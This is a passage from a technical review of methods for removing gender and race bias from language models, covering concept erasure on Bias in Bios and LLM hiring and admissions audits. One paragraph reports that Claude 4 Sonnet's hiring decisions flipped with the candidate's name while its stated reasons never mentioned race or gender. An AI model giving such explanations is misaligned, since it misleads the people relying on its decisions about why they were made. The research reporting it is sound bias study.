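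The comparison fails most clearly when the text contains no answer. In question answering, the passage always contains the answer, and the swapped examples train the model to use the passage rather than what it learned earlier. A model that answers "Taiwan" when the passage names Taiwan may still associate the question with Germany. Similarly, a model trained on swapped text might continue with "he" after a passage introduces a male nurse, but still default to "she" when the passage doesn't indicate the nurse's gender.

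## Biographies: erasing gender from a model's internal representations

Researchers can edit the vectors that a model computes from text instead of changing the text it learns from. They often test this on the biographies that Webster and colleagues used with BERT. De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected these 397,340 English biographies for *Bias in Bios*, each with an opening sentence that states the person's occupation. They removed that sentence and trained classifiers to predict which of 28 occupations the person had from the remaining text.

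The simplest classifier recognised 71% of male surgeons but only 54.5% of female ones. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test set and 11.6% of the surgeons it recognised, so a recruiter who relied on it would see a smaller share of women than the occupation contains. In general, the fewer women an occupation had, the worse the three classifiers were at recognising them, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.86.

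### Deleting names and pronouns

De-Arteaga and colleagues then deleted each person's first name and eleven words such as "she", "his" and "Mr", and retrained the classifiers. Accuracy stayed about the same and the gaps shrank, but the correlations were still 0.71 to 0.74. To see how much gender information was left, they took equal numbers of men and women from each of 21 occupations and trained new classifiers to predict gender from the reduced text. The best one was right 68.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

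The words that most often revealed gender included "women", "husband" and "mother". Without the pronouns, the occupation classifier put more weight on "women", which suggests that it used the word as a proxy for gender. Deleting more words would not solve this, because many words correlate at least slightly with gender.

A classifier can still respond to a word that was deleted from its training text. De-Arteaga and colleagues trained a classifier on biographies with the pronouns removed, then gave it biographies that included them. It put more weight on "she" than a classifier trained with the word did. It could do this because it used ready-made word embeddings, in which "she" already had a vector similar to those of other words about women.

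They also tried a swap, though only on the test biographies. Removing the names and reversing the pronouns changed the predicted occupation for 4.6% to 12.2% of people, depending on the classifier. As they pointed out, this shows what a classifier would predict if the same biography used other pronouns, not what it would predict if the person were of the other gender, since much else in the biography might then be different. Swapping words in the training text has the same limit, and it did not change BERT's gap on these biographies.

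### Making the average woman and the average man the same

Concept erasure changes a representation so that a given class of predictor can no longer predict a concept from it. The best-known method for linear predictors is *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023). It needs only a set of representations and the gender of the person each one describes, not a list of words.

A linear predictor multiplies each number in a representation x by a weight and adds up the results. Belrose and colleagues proved that three conditions are equivalent:

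- No linear predictor of gender has a lower loss than one that gives everybody the same score.
- The average representation is the same for women and men.
- Every number in the representation has zero covariance with the gender label.

The second implies the first. If women and men have the same average representation, any linear predictor gives them the same average score. The losses normally used to train such predictors are convex, so replacing each person's score with their group's average never raises the loss. Everyone then has the same score, so a constant predictor does at least as well. Conversely, if the averages differ, a linear predictor can beat a constant one by giving a small weight to the direction in which they differ.

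The second and third conditions are nearly the same statement. If p is the share of women, and d is the average representation of women minus that of men, then

Cov(x, gender) = p(1 − p) d

which is zero exactly when d is zero.

Many edits would make the averages equal, including one that replaces every representation with zeros. LEACE is the linear edit that does so while moving the representations as little as possible, measured by mean squared distance:

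r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average of all the representations. W "whitens" the data, rescaling and recombining the numbers so that they have equal variance and are uncorrelated. P keeps only the part that covaries with gender, W⁺ undoes the whitening, and the formula subtracts the result from x.

With two groups, this simplifies. Let Σ be the matrix of variances and covariances of the numbers in x, and let a = Σ⁻¹d. Then

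r(x) = x − d [a·(x − μ)] / (a·d)

Every representation moves parallel to the line between the average representation for men and the average for women. The fraction determines how far each one moves, and it depends partly on how the numbers in the representation correlate.

### Two nurses and two programmers

In an invented example, a representation has two numbers. The second is 1 for nurses and −1 for programmers. The first combines occupation with gender, and equals the second number plus 1 for women and the second number minus 1 for men. Female nurses, male nurses, female programmers and male programmers are equally common.

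| Person | Original | After LEACE | First number set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | (2, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Male nurse | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Female programmer | (0, −1) | (−1, −1) | (0, −1) |
| Male programmer | (−2, −1) | (−1, −1) | (0, −1) |

The average woman is at (1, 0) and the average man at (−1, 0), so d = (2, 0). The two numbers have variances of 2 and 1 and a covariance of 1, so a = (2, −2) and a·d = 4. The formula then subtracts x₁ − x₂ from the first number and leaves the second unchanged.

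The difference x₁ − x₂ is the gender part of the first number. LEACE can isolate it because the second number shows how much of the first comes from occupation. The last column of the table shows the result of removing the direction d by orthogonal projection, as the projection method for word embeddings does. This also hides gender, but the mean squared distance is 2 instead of LEACE's 1, because it removes the occupation part of the first number too.

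The same calculation shows how erasure can also affect proxies for gender. Any cue that shifts the average representation of women away from that of men contributes to d, whether it is "she", "husband" or a women's college, and the edit removes that contribution. A word swap affects only the cues someone has listed. However, erasure requires gender labels for people, and it applies only to the representations that have gone through the edit, leaving the model that produced them unchanged.

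### The gap on BERT's biographies

Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE to BERT's last-layer vectors for whole biographies. Linear classifiers could then no longer predict gender from the vectors better than chance, while an occupation classifier's accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The root-mean-square gap across occupations fell from 0.198 to 0.084, and the correlation between an occupation's gap and its share of women fell from 0.867 to 0.392.

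Refitting the occupation classifier on the edited vectors brought accuracy back up to 78.1%, but the gap rose to 0.158, undoing about two thirds of the earlier reduction.

One likely reason is that LEACE equalises the averages of all women and all men, whereas the gap compares women and men within an occupation. Suppose three quarters of the nurses in the example are women and three quarters of the programmers are men. The average woman is now also something of a nurse, so d points partly towards nursing. After LEACE, both numbers in each representation are equal, and the four groups lie along a line:

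| Person | Share of all people | Position after LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| Female programmer | 1/8 | −1.5 |
| Male programmer | 3/8 | −0.5 |
| Female nurse | 3/8 | 0.5 |
| Male nurse | 1/8 | 1.5 |

Women and men both have an average position of zero, as the theorem requires. But female and male nurses are still a full point apart, and a classifier fitted to these positions could treat them differently. The edit has overcorrected, since the female nurses are now closer to the programmers than the male nurses are. BERT's vectors have hundreds of dimensions and show no such reversal overall, but equal averages do not guarantee equal treatment there either.

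### Reading gender after a linear edit

In the second table, gender alternates along the line: woman, man, woman, man. A predictor that can use several cut-off points recovers it perfectly. Even with a single cut-off at zero, guessing "woman" above it and "man" below is right 75% of the time, because everyone above zero is a nurse and three quarters of the nurses are women. This does not contradict the theorem, which concerns the loss and not the number of correct guesses. The few wrong guesses are for people far from the cut-off, so a predictor trained on the loss cannot lower it by using this rule.

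Even a linear occupation classifier may reveal gender. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) gives an example with four clusters of people, one in each quadrant of a plane. If the women are in two diagonally opposite quadrants and the men are in the other two, no straight line separates them. But a linear model with four classes can identify a person's quadrant, which determines their gender. This is possible because the model picks the class with the highest linear score, and picking the highest is not a linear operation.

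They proved that, with only two classes, the predictions reveal no more about gender than a linear rule could find in the representation directly. The proof assumes that no single cut-off predicts gender either. This condition is stronger than equal averages, and the nurses and programmers do not meet it.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested both cases on BERT's representations of the biographies, using an earlier linear eraser called RLACE. Classifiers that chose between two occupations revealed little about gender. They then trained models to use whatever classes helped a second model predict gender, and 4 to 8 classes were enough to recover almost all the information. Those classes were not occupations, so the experiment shows how much a linear model could reveal but doesn't measure what an ordinary occupation classifier reveals.

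Nonlinear predictors are harder to defend against. Belrose and colleagues conjectured that nobody can hide a concept from all of them without damaging the representation, unless they know in detail how the data arose. They left open whether a network trained with LEACE in place would learn to encode gender nonlinearly instead.

### Keeping the information about occupation

Erasure can also remove too much. In the second version of the example, moving people along d changes how much they look like nurses, because most nurses are women. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, proposed a method called SPLICE to prevent this. It looks for the smallest linear edit P that meets two conditions:

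P Cov(x, gender) = 0

P Cov(x, occupation) = Cov(x, occupation)

The first condition is the same as in LEACE. The second keeps the covariance between the representation and the occupation exactly as it was.

They also proved that the second condition often makes no difference. If two edits remove the same directions, a new linear classifier fitted without a penalty on large weights will make identical predictions after either edit. In the first table, LEACE turns a female nurse into (1, 1) and the cruder projection turns her into (0, 1), but in both cases the only information left is the second number. A classifier can adjust its weights to suit either form. Moving the representations as little as possible, as LEACE does, is therefore also irrelevant here. The choice of edit matters when the fitting penalises large weights or when the classifier isn't refitted.

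For the first of these cases, Holstege and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to tell professors from other people, varying how strongly being a professor correlated with being male in the training data. They tested it on biographies without this correlation. As the training correlation grew stronger, SPLICE became more accurate relative to LEACE, both overall and for the group with the worst results.

For the second case, they edited the last layer of several Llama models without retraining. The models completed sentences about people such as a plumber, a nurse or a waitress. Some of these words have a gender by definition ("waitress") and others only by stereotype ("nurse"). The table shows how strongly each kind of gender affected the choice between "he" and "she". A score of 3.59 means one step on the scale from female to male multiplies the odds of "he" by 3.59, and a score of 1 means no effect.

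| Model and edit | Stereotyped gender | Factual gender |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, unedited | 3.59 | 15.71 |
| Llama 2 7B, LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 |
| Llama 2 7B, SPLICE | 0.79 | 24.27 |
| Llama 3 8B, unedited | 3.98 | 19.02 |
| Llama 3 8B, LEACE | 0.88 | 7.68 |
| Llama 3 8B, SPLICE | 0.82 | 13.43 |

LEACE and SPLICE both almost eliminate the stereotype. LEACE also makes Llama 3 much less sensitive to the difference between a waiter and a waitress. SPLICE, which keeps a covariance fixed, limits this damage but still changes the models' behaviour. After SPLICE, factual gender had a weaker effect than before in Llama 3 and a considerably stronger one in Llama 2.

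These results give some support to the idea that a model represents stereotyped and factual gender somewhat separately, since one edit can nearly remove stereotyped gender and leave much of the factual gender. A pronoun swap cannot distinguish the two without a list of words that are gendered by definition.

### What non-linear erasure costs

Several teams have tried to hide gender from non-linear predictors too. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) first tested earlier methods by training a range of non-linear predictors on the biographies' representations after erasure and reporting the most accurate one. Even after the best earlier method, this predictor identified gender 8 percentage points better than chance from the ordinary BERT and 14 points better from a BERT fine-tuned to recognise occupations.

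Obliviator changes the representations in many small steps. At each step, it measures how strongly any smooth function of the representation correlates with gender, and trains a small network to reduce that correlation. Covariance, which LEACE sets to zero, captures only straight-line relationships. With a suitable choice of functions, Obliviator's broader measure is zero only if the representation and gender are independent.

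Obliviator reduced the gender predictors' accuracy to about chance, but it also made the occupation classifier less accurate. This loss of accuracy was smaller for Llama 3.2 1B and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model than for BERT and GPT-2. Akbari and colleagues think that more capable models represent gender and occupation more separately, and that the loss may therefore reflect the model more than the real world.

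That can be only partly right. If a representation is completely independent of gender, every prediction made from it is too, so the classifier must assign the same mix of occupations to women and men. If three quarters of the women are nurses and three quarters of the men are programmers, no such classifier can be more than 75% accurate. De-Arteaga and colleagues found a gender imbalance in almost every occupation in their data, though usually a smaller one.

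*MUtE* (Saillenfest, 2026) first uses a predictor to guess the gender behind each representation. It then rotates all the representations and reshapes each number in them, separately for the two genders, so that its values follow a standard bell curve. After enough rounds of rotating and reshaping, women's and men's representations have nearly the same distribution, and a non-linear predictor does no better than always guessing the more common gender. The table compares MUtE with FaRM and KRaM, two earlier non-linear erasers, on BERT's representations of the biographies.

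| Edit | Occupation accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% | 0.164 |
| FaRM | 55.4% | 0.082 |
| KRaM | 51.2% | 0.056 |
| MUtE | 70.2% | 0.091 |

MUtE keeps far more information about occupation than the other two, with a similar or slightly larger gap. The classifier here was trained on the edited representations, so the best comparison with LEACE is the 0.158 after refitting, although the classifiers were of different types. Hiding gender from non-linear predictors seems to reduce the gap further while lowering accuracy by about ten points.

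Each step of MUtE is reversible, so a woman's representation can be run forwards through the steps and then backwards through the men's version of them. This gives an estimate of what her representation would be if she were a man. Saillenfest used this for a kind of CDA without text, adding 50,000 of these counterfactuals to 50,000 original representations and training an occupation classifier on both. The gap fell from 0.171 to 0.105, and accuracy fell from 78.3% to 76.1%. This reduced the gap nearly as much as erasure did, with about a fifth of the accuracy loss. In use, the classifier still receives unedited representations, so gender remains readable, but the classifier relies on it less.

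*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) has the most accurate results so far. The method trains one network to compress a representation x into a new one, z, and a second network to rebuild x from z and the person's gender. A penalty discourages any dependence between z and gender, using the same kind of measure as Obliviator. Because the second network receives gender separately, z only needs to contain the rest of the information in x.

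The table shows how accurately classifiers could predict occupation from the erased biographies when each method hid gender about equally well. The two figures for Obliviator are for versions trained without and with occupation labels. Simai and colleagues use no occupation labels.

| Model | Gender accuracy | Simai and colleagues | Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56% | 74% | 56% and 61% |
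| GPT-2 | 58% | 70% | 56% to 65% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 57% | 76% | 50% to 70% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 63% | 81% | 66% to 74% |

For BERT, the 56% gender accuracy is close to chance, and the 74% occupation accuracy is only a few points below what other studies report for unedited representations. Llama's edited representations retain more gender information, with 63% gender accuracy, so its higher occupation accuracy is less impressive than it looks.

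Simai and colleagues also proved that if the second network rebuilds x perfectly and z is independent of gender, then z keeps all the information in x that is not about gender. But the proof assumes that gender is independent of everything else in the representation, which is false for occupations such as nurse and surgeon because they are correlated with gender. They acknowledge this, and in a simulation they found that small violations of the assumption did little harm. The figures in the table measure how well the method hides gender, not the gap between women and men in the same occupation.

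### Turning an edited representation back into text

Because it is hard to tell from a vector what an edit has changed, Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues (2025) converted edited representations back into biographies in *A Practical Method for Generating String Counterfactuals*. One model generates a draft from the edited vector. A second model compares the draft's vector with the edited one and corrects the text, repeating this up to 20 times.

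The researchers tried three edits: LEACE, MiMiC and MiMiC+. MiMiC gives women's representations the same averages and covariances as men's, or the reverse. MiMiC+ does the same, then pushes each representation further towards the other gender. Because the conversion itself alters the text, the researchers compared the results with biographies that had been converted without any edit.

Pronouns and titles changed most, as expected, but many words that no swap list would contain also changed. When MiMiC changed men's biographies into women's, "domestic" and "maternal" became more common, and "enterprise" and "hardware" became rarer. Male doctors' titles often changed from "Dr." to "Ms". In the opposite direction, "developer" became more common and "classrooms" rarer. MiMiC+ went furthest, turning a Florida lawyer named Barry Wax into a "Ms. Barry" who practises family law and handles child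 custody, none of which was in the original.

LEACE is supposed to remove gender without replacing it, but English biographies rarely avoid pronouns. After LEACE, readers thought 66% of the women's biographies were about men, up from 11%, and found only 8% unclear. "Babies" and "compassion" also became rarer in the women's biographies, while "colleagues" and "teach" became more common in the men's. So the direction that LEACE removes contains proxies for gender as well as pronouns, and some of those proxies are clearly stereotypes.

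The conversion is far from exact and sometimes changes places, numbers and universities, so it is hard to attribute any single change to gender. A stronger edit can change even more of the text. When Saillenfest converted MUtE's counterfactuals into text in the same way, 85% of the gendered words matched the intended gender, compared with 65% for an edit like MiMiC, but the text kept much less of the original wording.

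Avitan and colleagues then trained a RoBERTa-based occupation classifier on the original and new biographies together. The gap here is in percentage points.

| Training text | Occupation accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.4% | 14.3 |
| Converted without an edit | 81.5% | 13.7 |
| Gender words deleted | 85.3% | 11.2 |
| Original and LEACE text | 86.6% | 13.0 |
| Original and MiMiC text | 86.1% | 12.1 |
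| Original and MiMiC+ text | 85.8% | 10.6 |

All three kinds of added text narrowed the gap with little or no loss of accuracy. The most stereotyped text worked best. This makes sense because each new biography keeps its original occupation label, so the "Ms. Barry" who handles child custody is still labeled an attorney. A classifier trained on her biography is less likely to treat such words as evidence against being an attorney. The result also fits the toy model of label-preserving edits, since MiMiC+ changes the most features.

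But the benefit over simpler methods is small. Only MiMiC+ did better than deleting the gender words, by 0.6 points. Avitan and colleagues did not test an ordinary swap of pronouns and names, so their results do not show how much of the improvement came from changing words like "maternal" and "hardware" rather than "she" and "he".

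## Hiring and admissions: removing race and gender directions inside chat models

An employer can now give a chat model a résumé and ask whether to interview the applicant. To test these models for bias, researchers show a model the same résumé under two names, such as Todd Baker and Tamika Williams, and compare the answers. They use the name swap here only as a test, and try to remove the bias by editing the model's internal vectors.

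In a 2004 economics experiment, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent made-up résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Those with typically White names received 50% more callbacks than those with typically Black names. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran a similar experiment on 14 models. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in the name. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, called back only the White candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443. This difference of 510 pairs made its callback rate 2.1 percentage points higher for White candidates. Of the 13 later models, none significantly favoured White candidates, and nine favoured Black candidates by up to 3.0 points.

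### Finding the part of a vector that responds to a name

*On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (Nguyen and Tan, 2025) studies two small chat models from 2024, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. The models made admissions decisions for 20 American universities and hiring decisions for 40 kinds of job, all about made-up applicants. Each admissions profile gives a grade average, the number of clubs and recommendation letters, and a first name typical of Asian, Black, Latino or White people.

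These are toy decisions. Gemma's prompt describes a university that admits 1% of applicants, but Gemma admitted 55%. The researchers also looked for prompts on which the models treated the groups differently, so their results do not show how common such differences are.

Gemma admitted 62% of the White applicants and 50% of the Black ones. To measure bias, Nguyen and Tan take a model's four decisions on each profile, one for each group with the same qualifications, and write them as ones and zeros. The bias score is the standard deviation of the four numbers, times 100, averaged over all profiles. It is 0 if the decisions never differ, and 50 if the model always accepts two groups and rejects the other two. Gemma's admissions score was 13.54, so the decisions differed for roughly 30% of the profiles.

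Instructions did not help. Telling Gemma not to discriminate raised its hiring score from 8.55 to 20.34. Telling it more emphatically that race must not influence the decision made it reject everybody, which brought the score to zero but made the model useless for hiring.

Nguyen and Tan then looked for a "race subspace", a set of directions in the model's vector for the last token of the prompt. Suppose Scott has good grades and Deandre has poor ones. The researchers first ask the model about Scott's qualifications under the name Deandre. Then they run Scott's original profile, but replace part of its vector h with the same part of the vector from Deandre's profile:

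h′ = (I − P) h(Scott) + P h(Deandre)

The projection P keeps only the part of a vector inside the subspace, and I − P keeps the rest. Training adjusts the subspace so that the edited run gives the same answer as the run with the swapped name for as many pairs of applicants as possible. On new pairs, the two answers matched up to 85% of the time for Gemma and 72% for Llama, compared with 50% for guessing.

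This shows that much of a name's influence passes through the subspace, but that influence may include more than race. The training target is the decision under the other name, so the subspace can capture anything about a name that changes decisions, including gender. It is also large, covering 500 of the 2,048 dimensions in Gemma's vectors.

### Averaging over races or projecting race out

Nguyen and Tan tried two ways of removing race. Averaging replaces each applicant's component in the subspace with the average over applicants of all races. Projection sets the component to zero. If the component were a single number, say 9 for White applicants and 7 for Black ones, averaging would give everyone 8 and projection would give everyone 0. Both remove the difference, but averaging keeps the component close to the values that later layers normally receive, while projection may not.

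| Bias score | Original | After averaging | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, admissions | 13.54 | 5.75 | 2.60 |
| Gemma, hiring | 8.55 | 5.31 | 0 (rejects everyone) |
| Llama, admissions | 14.20 | 9.58 | 9.48 |
| Llama, hiring | 26.79 | 37.84 | 0 (rejects everyone) |

Projection gave the best usable result, cutting Gemma's admissions score by 80.8%, but it made both models unusable on hiring. Projecting out 500 random dimensions also made Gemma reject everyone, so the failure may come from deleting a quarter of the vector rather than from deleting race. Averaging was safer, cutting Gemma's score by 57.5% on admissions and 37.89% on hiring while raising the acceptance rate by no more than five points.

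On Llama's hiring decisions, averaging reversed the bias and made it larger. Before averaging, Llama hired 83% of the Asian applicants and 50% of the White applicants. Afterward, it hired 20% of the Asian applicants and 84.5% of the White applicants. This could happen if the rest of the vector also carried information about the name that biased decisions in the opposite direction. Averaging would then have removed the subspace's stronger effect and left only the opposite one.

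### From one task, prompt or cue to another

A word swap may miss names that are not on its list. An edit inside the model may similarly fail in a new setting if the model encodes race differently there. Nguyen and Tan tested this on Gemma by learning the race subspace in one setting and averaging over it in another.

| Learned on | Used on | Score before | Score after | Change in acceptance (points) |
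|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions | Hiring | 7.28 | 2.67 | +4.25 |
| Hiring | Admissions | 11.91 | 8.32 | +0.38 |
| Running text | Bulleted list | 9.50 | 3.11 | −37.19 |
| Bulleted list | Running text | 10.94 | 6.44 | +2.06 |
| Name | Stated race | 22.32 | 4.83 | +20.50 |
| Stated race | Name | 12.04 | 4.41 | +12.44 |

The subspace found with the admissions task worked well on hiring. It failed when the same admissions profile was formatted as a bulleted list, because Gemma then rejected nearly everyone, so the low score of 3.11 is meaningless.

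The last two rows come closest to the problem of unlisted names, because the subspace is learned from one cue and applied to another. When the profile stated the applicant's race, Gemma admitted only 19% of White applicants and 57% to 71% of the other groups, although it had favoured White names. The subspace learned from names brought these rates much closer together. But averaging the whole vector, without a subspace, did almost as well (5.05), so the improvement is weak evidence that the model represents race the same way whether it is stated or signalled by a name. The reverse test is more encouraging, because a subspace learned from stated race cut the score for names to 4.41, while averaging the whole vector raised it to 20.71.

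Nothing carried over in Llama, and applying its admissions subspace to hiring made the model accept every applicant. Nguyen and Tan conclude that race representations are specific to the decision and that each setting will need its own remedy. They don't mention holding back any names for testing, so even where the edit worked, it is unclear whether it would work on new names.

### Fair in a simple test, biased in a realistic one

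Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested larger models on 111 real résumés from people in information technology. They varied the names and pronouns and asked the models whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, and they averaged the results over the four.

In the simple version of the test, four open models with 12 to 27 billion parameters showed gaps of less than 2 points. The researchers then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. Three leading models at the time, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had gaps of 6 to 9 points. The largest gap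 in any setting was about 12 points. All the gaps that appeared favoured Black candidates over White candidates and women over men, even after the researchers deleted the passages about diversity from Meta's text.

One reason may be that the simple test was too easy to pass. Mistral accepted 87% of candidates in the simple test and 40% in the realistic version. If a model accepts nearly everyone, few candidates are close enough to the threshold for a name to change the result.

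Asking the three leading models to reason briefly before answering removed the gap, but adding an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. For 63 résumés, Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed when the name changed, but its explanations never mentioned race or gender. Given the same résumé under two names, it recommended Tamika Williams for her long experience in government and military technology and turned down Todd Baker partly because his background was in government and the military.

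*Bias after Prompting* (2025) also found that none of several prompts meant to reduce bias worked consistently across models, tasks and groups. The tests covered coreference resolution and question answering.

### Moving everyone to the midpoint

Karvonen and Marks got much better results with affine editing, which resembles averaging but changes only one direction for race and one for gender. They found the directions with a separate set of synthetic decision prompts, which a language model had written for an earlier study. For race, they averaged the model's vectors over the prompts about White people and over those about Black people, at each layer. They subtracted one average from the other, divided each number by its standard deviation so that a few large numbers would not dominate, and scaled the result to length one. Call this direction u, and the two averages r₁ and r₂. The midpoint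 between the groups along u is

b = ½ (r₁·u + r₂·u)

and the edit moves every vector v to that midpoint:

v′ = v − (v·u − b) u

The dot product v′·u equals b for every candidate, and the rest of the vector is unchanged. Dividing by the standard deviations tilts u away from the line between the two groups' averages, so the edit, unlike LEACE, does not guarantee that those averages become equal. The researchers apply the edit to every token at every layer while the model reads the résumé.

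After the edit, the gaps were typically below 1 point and always below 2.5. Karvonen and Marks also tested the edit on a proxy for race. They replaced the names with membership of the alumni network of a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly White one (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges. In this test and another with General Motors as the employer, the gaps reached 7.6 points, and the edit reduced them to 2.5 or less in most cases.

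This is some of the best evidence that a concept-level edit can change how a model responds to cues that weren't in the data used to make the edit. Colleges also differ in prestige and other ways, as the researchers acknowledge, but removing a race direction found with unrelated prompts probably wouldn't have shrunk the gap if race had played no part in it.

The edit reduced general ability by different amounts in different models. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Mistral Small 24B lost a tenth of a point and Gemma 2 27B lost about half a point. Gemma 3 27B lost 1.1 points, and the smaller Gemma 3 12B lost 3.7, falling from 73.2% to 69.5%.

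Setting the component to zero instead of the midpoint stopped the Gemma 3 models from giving valid answers. Projection had similarly broken the smaller models on hiring.

MMLU may understate the edit's side effects on hiring decisions. In the realistic setting, the edit raised the share of candidates that Gemma 3 12B accepted from 53.5% to 67%, and it probably made this model more lenient in general. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias. But closing a 12-point gap by raising the lower group adds only 6 points to the average, and closing two such gaps, one for race and one for gender, adds 12, which is still less than the 13.5-point rise.

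### Why the two studies disagree

Karvonen and Marks knew about the poor transfer in the earlier study, and took their directions from synthetic prompts partly to see whether the same problem would occur. It didn't, and several differences in design might explain why.

The most obvious difference is what each method learns. Nguyen and Tan fitted hundreds of dimensions to about 2,000 pairs, nearly all in one wording, to reproduce particular decisions. Such a subspace can easily absorb details of the prompt. Karvonen and Marks used the difference between two averages, which is much less able to fit such details, and their synthetic prompts covered 116 scenarios, so whatever was peculiar to one of them would mostly cancel out. The two methods also edit in different places. Nguyen and Tan changed one token at one layer, just before the answer, where the vector also has to carry the decision.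 Karvonen and Marks changed every token at every layer, so if race affected the decision through different tokens or layers in a new prompt, the edit would probably still remove it. Their models were also about four to thirteen times as large. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time.

The studies also measured different things. Karvonen and Marks compared acceptance rates, so if a model denies one Black candidate an interview because of their name and offers one to another because of theirs, the gap is zero. The bias score counts both decisions. Llama's original admissions rates were within 6 points of each other, yet its bias score implies that the decisions differed for at least 28% of profiles. Some of those differences may come from features of a name other than race, such as how the model splits it into tokens. Many decisions could therefore still depend on the name even when the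 gap is below 2.5 points.

Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, found this kind of instability in almost a million résumé summaries written by four models. The candidate's name hardly affected the factual sentences. It had more effect on the sentence that assessed the candidate's fit for the job, mostly in a small number of extreme cases. When a model then made hiring decisions from the summaries, names changed some decisions without consistently favouring any group, so an audit of average gaps could miss these changes.

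*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (Fuentes and Mueller, 2026) looked for bias inside three models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. To find a direction for competence, Fuentes and Mueller subtracted a model's average vector for novices' sentences ("I'm just starting to learn about this topic") from its average for experts' sentences. Pushing Gemma 2 2B along this direction raised its hiring rate from 50% to 75%, and pushing it the other way lowered the rate to 25%. They report that a person's stated group could shift the competence score even when the model's output showed no difference. However, their results for race and gender on career questions were not significant, so the evidence there is weaker than their general conclusion suggests.

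### Cues that are not names

Dialect can signal a speaker's race without using any of the words or names on a swap list. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) asked language models to make decisions about people based only on how they spoke. The models assigned speakers of African American English to less prestigious jobs, and were more likely to suggest convicting them of crimes and sentencing them to death. Yet the stereotypes the models expressed openly about African Americans were much more positive. These models are now old, but dialect is still hard to remove by swapping words because it runs through grammar and spelling.

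In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 résumés without names for jobs in Singapore and added only languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. The models they tested could still identify the candidate's ethnicity with F1 scores of at least 0.92, and gender with at least 0.91. They inferred ethnicity from languages and gender from hobbies and activities. Across 18 models, the decisions favoured résumés with markers of Chinese and Caucasian men.

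The researchers chose stereotypical markers, such as baking for women and martial arts for men, so gender would probably be harder to infer from real résumés. Some of the men's markers, such as a robotics club, could also count as relevant experience for a technical job. Still, an employer who deletes the names cannot assume that the model can no longer infer the candidate's group.

Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, separated names from other wording. They made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, with the same work history, education and skills. The versions for men and women differed in name, title, pronouns and a few descriptions. For example, Mr. Ryan Allen was a "technical lead", and Mrs. Emily Walker was a "people manager". Five models estimated a salary for each version,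 once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. The average estimate was 1.0% to 2.8% higher for men for all five models in both roles.

For 300 of the résumés, the researchers also combined the man's name, title and pronouns with the woman's descriptions, and the reverse. They tested four of the five models in both roles, and the masculine descriptions raised the estimate in all eight cases. The man's name, title and pronouns raised it significantly in only four, where they accounted for 32% to 59% of the gap. Even in those four cases, swapping only names, titles and pronouns would leave 41% to 68% of the gap. It is debatable how much of the rest is gender bias, since some employers may pay a technical lead more than a people manager.

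### When the bias favours women

The salary estimates favoured men, but most recent hiring tests favour women. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, GPT-3.5 Turbo's callback rate was 1.9 percentage points higher for men. Ten of the 12 later models with gender results favoured women, by up to 5.8 points, and the other two showed no clear gap. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues found the same preference for women in Japanese, with Japanese names and résumé formats. On a ten-point scale, five models scored women an average of 0.16 points higher than men, and telling the models to ignore gender made no significant difference.

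Removing the name eliminated nearly all of that gap. This result follows from the design, because the résumés differed only in the name and became identical without it. It does not show that removing names would work on real résumés, which contain other cues. Replacing the name with a placeholder also led GPT-4o to refuse 42% of those requests.

The preference for women was similar for nurses, secretaries, doctors and finance managers, so it does not follow job stereotypes. A stereotype test could therefore miss it. Two of the measures that Webster and colleagues used on BERT correlate a model's preferences with the share of women in each job. If a model favors women equally in every job, that correlation is zero and the model appears unbiased. Researchers who use such tests also need to compare how the model treats men and women overall.

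The change in the direction of the bias matters less for CDA that adds a swapped copy of the text, because this balances "he" and "she" regardless of which was more common. But a program that only replaces words for men, like the one by Görge and colleagues, could worsen the imbalance in a model that already favors women.

Swapping words in the pre-training text may also come too early to affect hiring preferences. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions*, compared ten raw models with versions that their developers had trained further to follow instructions and human preferences. The further training made the advantages for women and Black candidates about five times as large and more than doubled the penalty for disabled candidates. Part of this increase reflects a stronger response to candidates' details in general.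 The raw models hardly responded to qualifications either, and the further training made the weights on qualifications 3.4 to 4.5 times as large, so gender and race gained only a little relative to them.

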